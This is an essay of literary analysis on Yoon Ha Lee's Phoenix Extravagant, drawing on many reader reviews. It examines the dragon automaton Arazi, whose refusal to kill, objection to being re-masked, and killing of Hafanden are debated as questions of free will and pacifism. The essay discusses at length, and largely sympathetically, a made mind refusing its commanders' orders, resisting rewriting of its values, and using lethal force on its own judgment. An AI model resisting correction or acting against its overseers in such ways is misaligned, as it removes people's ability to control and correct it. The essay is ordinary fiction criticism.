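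Servitors can talk among themselves and choose whom to trust, so being ignored protects them. The ordinary automata are also ignored, but as far as anyone knows, they have no such private life. Cheris also has an advantage over Jebi because she can ask a servitor for help without first repainting its face.

Reactor published *Cutting Corners* in 2026, but the story is one of Lee's earliest treatments of the subject. Lee explains in a note on his website, also titled *Cutting Corners*, that he wrote the story at nineteen, then lost the file for more than a decade and couldn't remember the ending. In the story, artificial minds known as deuces fly the warships of two nations, Hausse and Lyonesse. Training a deuce costs almost as much as building its ship. When some of the deuces die in battle, Hausse finds it cheaper to put human pilots in the empty ships and treats them as expendable.

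Vaughn, the pilot who narrates, repeats the official view that "Ships are assets, not people", even when they have deuces. No one in the squadron has ever met a deuce with second thoughts about the war, but Vaughn admits "that was the programming too". The same caution applies to the automata on Hwaguk's streets, because if a maker has left a mind no way to object, its failure to object isn't evidence of what it wants.

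The surviving pilots eventually desert, and Vaughn broadcasts an invitation to humans and deuces on both sides to come with them. Axylus (2026), in *Reactor, March 2026*, complains that the decision to leave, the natural climax, happens off the page. The story does show all the Hausser deuces saluting the pilots as they pass the front. No ship had saluted since machines took over the fighting, until the squadron's captain revived the gesture just before she died. The deuces may only be copying her, and they stay behind to fight, though Vaughn expects them to follow.

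## Arazi as a weapon: the empire's orders, the rebels' demand and the dragon's refusal

Razan's human guards are easy to get around. Holly Hearts Books, a reviewer on Goodreads, complained that characters can bribe "literally any guard", and a reader on NetGalley enjoyed the scenes in which Jebi gets past the ministry's guards by pleading artistic habits. But Gautam Bhatia writes in Strange Horizons that people can neither corrupt the police automata nor beg them for mercy. This matters a great deal to a conquered people, because a policeman who takes money or feels pity can look the other way.

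Human occupiers, unlike automata, can also form attachments and marry into the local population. Vei's father holds a high rank in the Razanei army, but her two mothers, according to the Goodreads reviewer laurel, belong to the conquered people. Martin Cahill writes in Reactor that the Razanei set up automata wherever they conquer, which makes sense for an empire with so many territories to hold. Still, the ministry posts two humans with every two automata on guard, presumably to handle situations the masks don't provide for.

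Another Goodreads reviewer, Mike, says soldier and tank automata made the conquest of Hwaguk easy. Arazi was supposed to surpass them as a huge, dragon-shaped war engine. But a war engine has to kill whomever its officers tell it to, whereas an automaton on street patrol can mostly follow standing instructions.

### What Hafanden says it is for

In the Tor.com excerpt, Hafanden assures Jebi that working on Arazi will be "an act of the highest patriotism". Jebi suppresses a laugh and can't see how the work would benefit Hwaguk, especially if it puts more automata on the streets. Hafanden answers that disorder helps nobody, then argues that the two peoples must unite against Western encroachment.

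He has a point about the West. Jebi thinks Hwaguk's old ban on Western visitors worked well enough, but admits that Hwagugin who could afford electric lights and cars took to them quickly. A ban on traders also wouldn't stop the fleet in the last scene.

Hafanden's argument supports an alliance, though, not the conquest he is defending. He doesn't explain why Hwagugin have to lose their names and their art before they can fight beside Razan. The occupation even works against his stated aim, since the rebels it has created accept help from a Westerner called Red, whom Di Filippo describes as a rogue. The Frumious Consortium sees "a fractal spiral of justifications" in conquerors who think of themselves as potential victims. Such conquerors can always justify themselves by pointing to a stronger power farther away.

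When Jebi protests that they are not political, Hafanden replies that their role doesn't require them to be. He wants much the same from the dragon, which is supposed to supply force and leave the decisions to him.

### The two stories of Ppalgan-Namu

According to the ministry, Arazi went berserk on its first test run at Ppalgan-Namu, and its operator, the artist Issemi, lost control of it and died. Summaries of the novel disagree about the other victims. One says the dragon destroyed a garrison, while Reading the End describes the slaughter of an entire village and Tom Bookbeard, on FanFiAddict, describes a civilian massacre. A village seems more likely because Arazi's own account also concerns villagers, though the village could have had a garrison. If the ministry did claim that the dead were soldiers, it was also hiding civilian deaths.

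Once Arazi can talk, it tells Jebi that it refused Hafanden's order to kill the villagers. Hafanden then killed Issemi and had the villagers slaughtered to hide his failure to command the dragon. *Ppalgan namu* is Korean for "red tree", so the dead were presumably Hwagugin, the people he claims to be uniting with Razan. He had told Jebi that keeping the West out justified regrettable means, but covering up his own failure did nothing to further that cause.

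Blaming a malfunction protects Hafanden. If people knew that Arazi had refused an order, they would ask what the order was and who gave it. A malfunction instead raises technical questions, such as which glyphs were at fault, and those lead to Issemi, who is dead. Arazi can't contradict the story because it has no voice. The story also lets Hafanden openly commission a new mask as a repair, when its real purpose is to make the dragon obey next time.

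But the lie makes the repair harder. A painter who believed that Arazi was too violent would probably add restraints, and Hafanden needs fewer. He also has to show the old mask to somebody who can read it, and Jebi soon notices that its glyphs rule out violence. Vei may have known this already. She tells Jebi to stop the dragon going berserk, but later reveals that she and Issemi had been working together against the Razanei.

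### Whose pacifism is it?

Issemi's secret politics may explain Arazi's pacifism, since an artist who had to help build a weapon for an enemy could sabotage it by making it unwilling to kill. thevampiremars attributes the pacifism to "subtle sabotage in its creation", and a NetGalley reader considers the dragon a pacifist at heart, "in no small part due to its no-harm programming".

If so, perhaps Arazi merely obeyed. Hafanden ordered it to kill the villagers, but the mask's instruction against violence overrode his order. On this view, Issemi was the one who refused, before the test, and Arazi deserves no credit. Arazi remembers refusing, but it could be sincerely wrong about why it did nothing, just as people often make up reasons for things they would have done anyway.

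This argument would also mean that most people's values are not their own, because nobody chooses the character they start out with. But if some of Jebi's gentleness comes from the sister who raised them, it is still Jebi's. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have free will when they want to be moved by the desires that move them. Arazi does well by this standard, because once it can speak it stands by its refusal and objects to anyone taking its choices away.

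However, a painter might also be able to write Arazi's approval of its own character into the mask. Issemi also wanted Arazi's pacifism in order to sabotage an army, whereas most parents have no such motive for teaching their children kindness. So Arazi's approval helps its case but can't settle it.

Arazi's behavior after it gets a new mask is better evidence. The ban on violence was written on the old mask. Arazi eventually kills a man while wearing the new one, which Jebi painted, so the new mask cannot have ruled out killing in every case. If Arazi was free to kill from the day it put that mask on, then its refusal to be a weapon from that day on was a choice.

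Jebi probably didn't give Arazi a choice by accident, since they agonized over whether to give the dragon one at all. But they might have done so by keeping the ban and adding an instruction to protect Jebi. The two would then conflict only when somebody threatened Jebi's life, and Arazi would have had a choice at that moment and perhaps at no other.

### What Bongsunga wants

Bongsunga also wants the dragon, and according to Bhatia, she tells Jebi that binding Arazi to their will is a duty to the revolution and to their people. Judging by the page numbers, this happens while Arazi is still chained under the Summer Palace. Hafanden has ordered Jebi to paint a mask that will make the dragon fight for Razan, and Bongsunga is asking for one that will turn it against Razan.

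She has a strong case. The rebels face an army with tanks and automata, and The Frumious Consortium suspects they will fail, because people who fight superior technology nearly always lose. Arazi might change that. Every month the occupation lasts, the ministry can grind up more of Hwaguk's art and send out more patrols. If Jebi can end the occupation sooner by using Arazi and doesn't, other people will suffer because of Jebi's scruples.

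Goodreads' *Phoenix Extravagant Quotes* includes a line about the artists, grocers and tailors who "won't be given a choice when the guns begin to speak again", so Bongsunga could fairly ask why a dragon should get one. In another line, which laurel quotes, somebody asks what use a principle is if holding to it means losing the people it was meant to protect.

Arazi also has a stake in the outcome. If the rebels lose and the ministry recaptures the dragon, a painter will give it another mask, and the ministry will check the grammar more carefully than before. So Arazi's freedom may depend on people it won't fight for. Jebi has already rewritten a mind without its permission, and so can't credibly object that doing so is unthinkable.

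Arazi answers on page 173 by asking Jebi not to give automata "the means to think and then take away our choices". A maker who wants perfect obedience can build a machine that doesn't think, but has to accept that a thinking one may refuse. Arazi doesn't dispute that the rebels' cause is just or that they need help, and it doesn't say that nobody should build war machines.

A new mask would be worse than conscription, even in a good cause. Bongsunga could reply that armies take choices away from thinking beings all the time, and that countries fighting for survival have often used conscription. But a new mask would remove the ability to desert, aim to miss or go to prison, all of which a conscript can still do, and possibly the wish to do so.

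She could also point out that Razan gave Arazi its mind, so the rebels aren't taking back anything they gave. That is true of the rebels, but Jebi would have to paint the mask, and Jebi gave Arazi the means to say what it thinks.

Bookbeard describes Arazi, Jebi and Vei as aiding the rebels, so the dragon objects to being bound and to killing, not to helping. But its presence also endangers them. Razanei soldiers spot the dragon on its practice flights, and Hafanden's artillery then shells the camp. The rebels take on the risk of having a dragon without gaining its firepower, and it would be hard to blame Bongsunga for resenting this.

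### Killing Hafanden

During the attack on the camp, Hafanden shoots Jebi, who has just wrecked his tanks with an earthquake. Jebi passes out, and Arazi kills Hafanden.

thevampiremars accepts that the killing may be justified, since Arazi does it to save Jebi's life, but finds that it contradicts the dragon's defining trait and that Lee passes over it far too quickly. Arazi is "a bit bummed out" and has no time to think about what it has done. This is a fair complaint about the pacing. A character who has refused to kill for most of a novel ought to have something to say after doing it.

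Whether Arazi contradicts itself is less clear. Some pacifists reject all killing, and if Arazi is one of them, killing Hafanden is a lapse. Others reject war but would use force to stop somebody from murdering a friend. At Ppalgan-Namu, Arazi refused an official's order to kill villagers. Hafanden is armed and has just shot Jebi. Arazi could refuse the first killing and carry out the second without changing its principles, though a dragon of its size might have pinned him down instead.

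*Phoenix Extravagant Quotes* also quotes someone who opposes war and slaughter but adds, "There wasn’t time for a more peaceful solution." Goodreads doesn't identify the speaker or the occasion, but the reasoning would suit Arazi here.

The killing is also the best evidence that Arazi can choose. Jebi is unconscious and can't give it an order or ask for help, and the empire hasn't told it to kill a deputy minister. Whatever instructions the mask contains, they leave the decision to Arazi.

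Bongsunga might find this harder to forgive than a consistent refusal. Arazi will kill for one friend, but not for the rebels, who have families and friends of their own. Most people make that distinction, and stopping a gunman is different from joining an army. Still, Arazi can no longer tell the rebels that it never kills, so it has to say that it won't kill for them.

thevampiremars also suspects that a torture scene exists only to make Hafanden's death acceptable, and asks whether he would have deserved execution without it. He had already killed Issemi and ordered the slaughter of a village. If he deserves to die for anything, it is surely for that, and Arazi was there.

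### Leaving the war

When Jebi, Vei and Arazi leave the rebels, they take artworks that the ministry can no longer turn into pigment, which limits the number of automata it can build. This way of fighting Razan suits a pacifist because it reduces the supply of weapons without hurting anybody. It also fits Lee's hope, which he shared with The Fantasy Inn host Tippens, that readers would think about "what it costs us when culture is destroyed".

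The plan has limits. One dragon can carry only so much, the ministry can probably grind up Razanei art if it gets desperate, and the automata already on the streets will stay there. Hwagugin also can't see their own treasures, at least for now, but paintings taken out of the country can still be brought back, unlike those the ministry has ground into powder.

Arazi's departure also keeps it away from both armies and their painters. It is apparently bound for the moon, where the Celestials live and are visible through telescopes. This may not be far enough, because a NetGalley reader mentions that the Razanei are trying to build something to take them there.

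Many readers disliked this ending. Caroline, on Goodreads, thought the destination made no sense and checked whether the book was the first in a series. thevampiremars liked the idea that the world needs artists as well as revolutionaries, but felt that Jebi could have found a more substantial way to help. Deyke found the ending subversive because it leaves things unresolved, and worried that it cheapened everything before it, but suspected that this was the point. But Adri, also on Goodreads, thought taking up arms would have been the expected end to Jebi's story and was glad that Lee showed other possibilities.

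Lee told The Korea Herald that he wrote no sequel because of the Korean War, which grew out of the way the occupation ended. After Japan's surrender in 1945, Soviet and American troops divided the country between them, and war broke out in 1950. The approaching fleet hints at a similar future for Hwaguk. A sequel that followed this history would probably bring more armies that wanted a dragon, and Arazi would have to refuse them too. Reading the End had hoped for a more cheerful sequel in which the three fly around the world committing "petty crimes, but for justice".

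### Does the rebellion crowd out the dragon?

Bookbeard loved the first half, but the second disappointed him. He felt that the rebellion was neither Jebi's nor Arazi's, and that it replaced an original question about the minds of automata with a plot he had read many times. He thought the ending rescued the second half but gave only glimpses of the book it could have been. The Captain, a reviewer on Goodreads, also wanted more about the dragon working out what it wanted from life. Caroline complained that Arazi was offstage for most of the book.

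Bhatia disagrees, at least about the conflict. He thinks Arazi's answer to Bongsunga's demand sets up a struggle that lasts until the end. Cahill also sees a continuous story, in which Arazi searches for its purpose and tries to escape a war that would crush its individuality.

Refusing Hafanden is morally easy for Arazi, because he wants it to murder villagers. The rebels matter to Arazi's story because only a sympathetic cause can test whether it has the right to refuse, and Bongsunga supplies one. The raid, the shelling and the flight from the camp keep up the pressure on Arazi to fight.

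But Bookbeard is right that the novel neglects the other automata. The second half focuses on one dragon that can already speak for itself. Jebi never frees any of the machines that patrol the streets, so nobody learns whether they would also refuse their orders.
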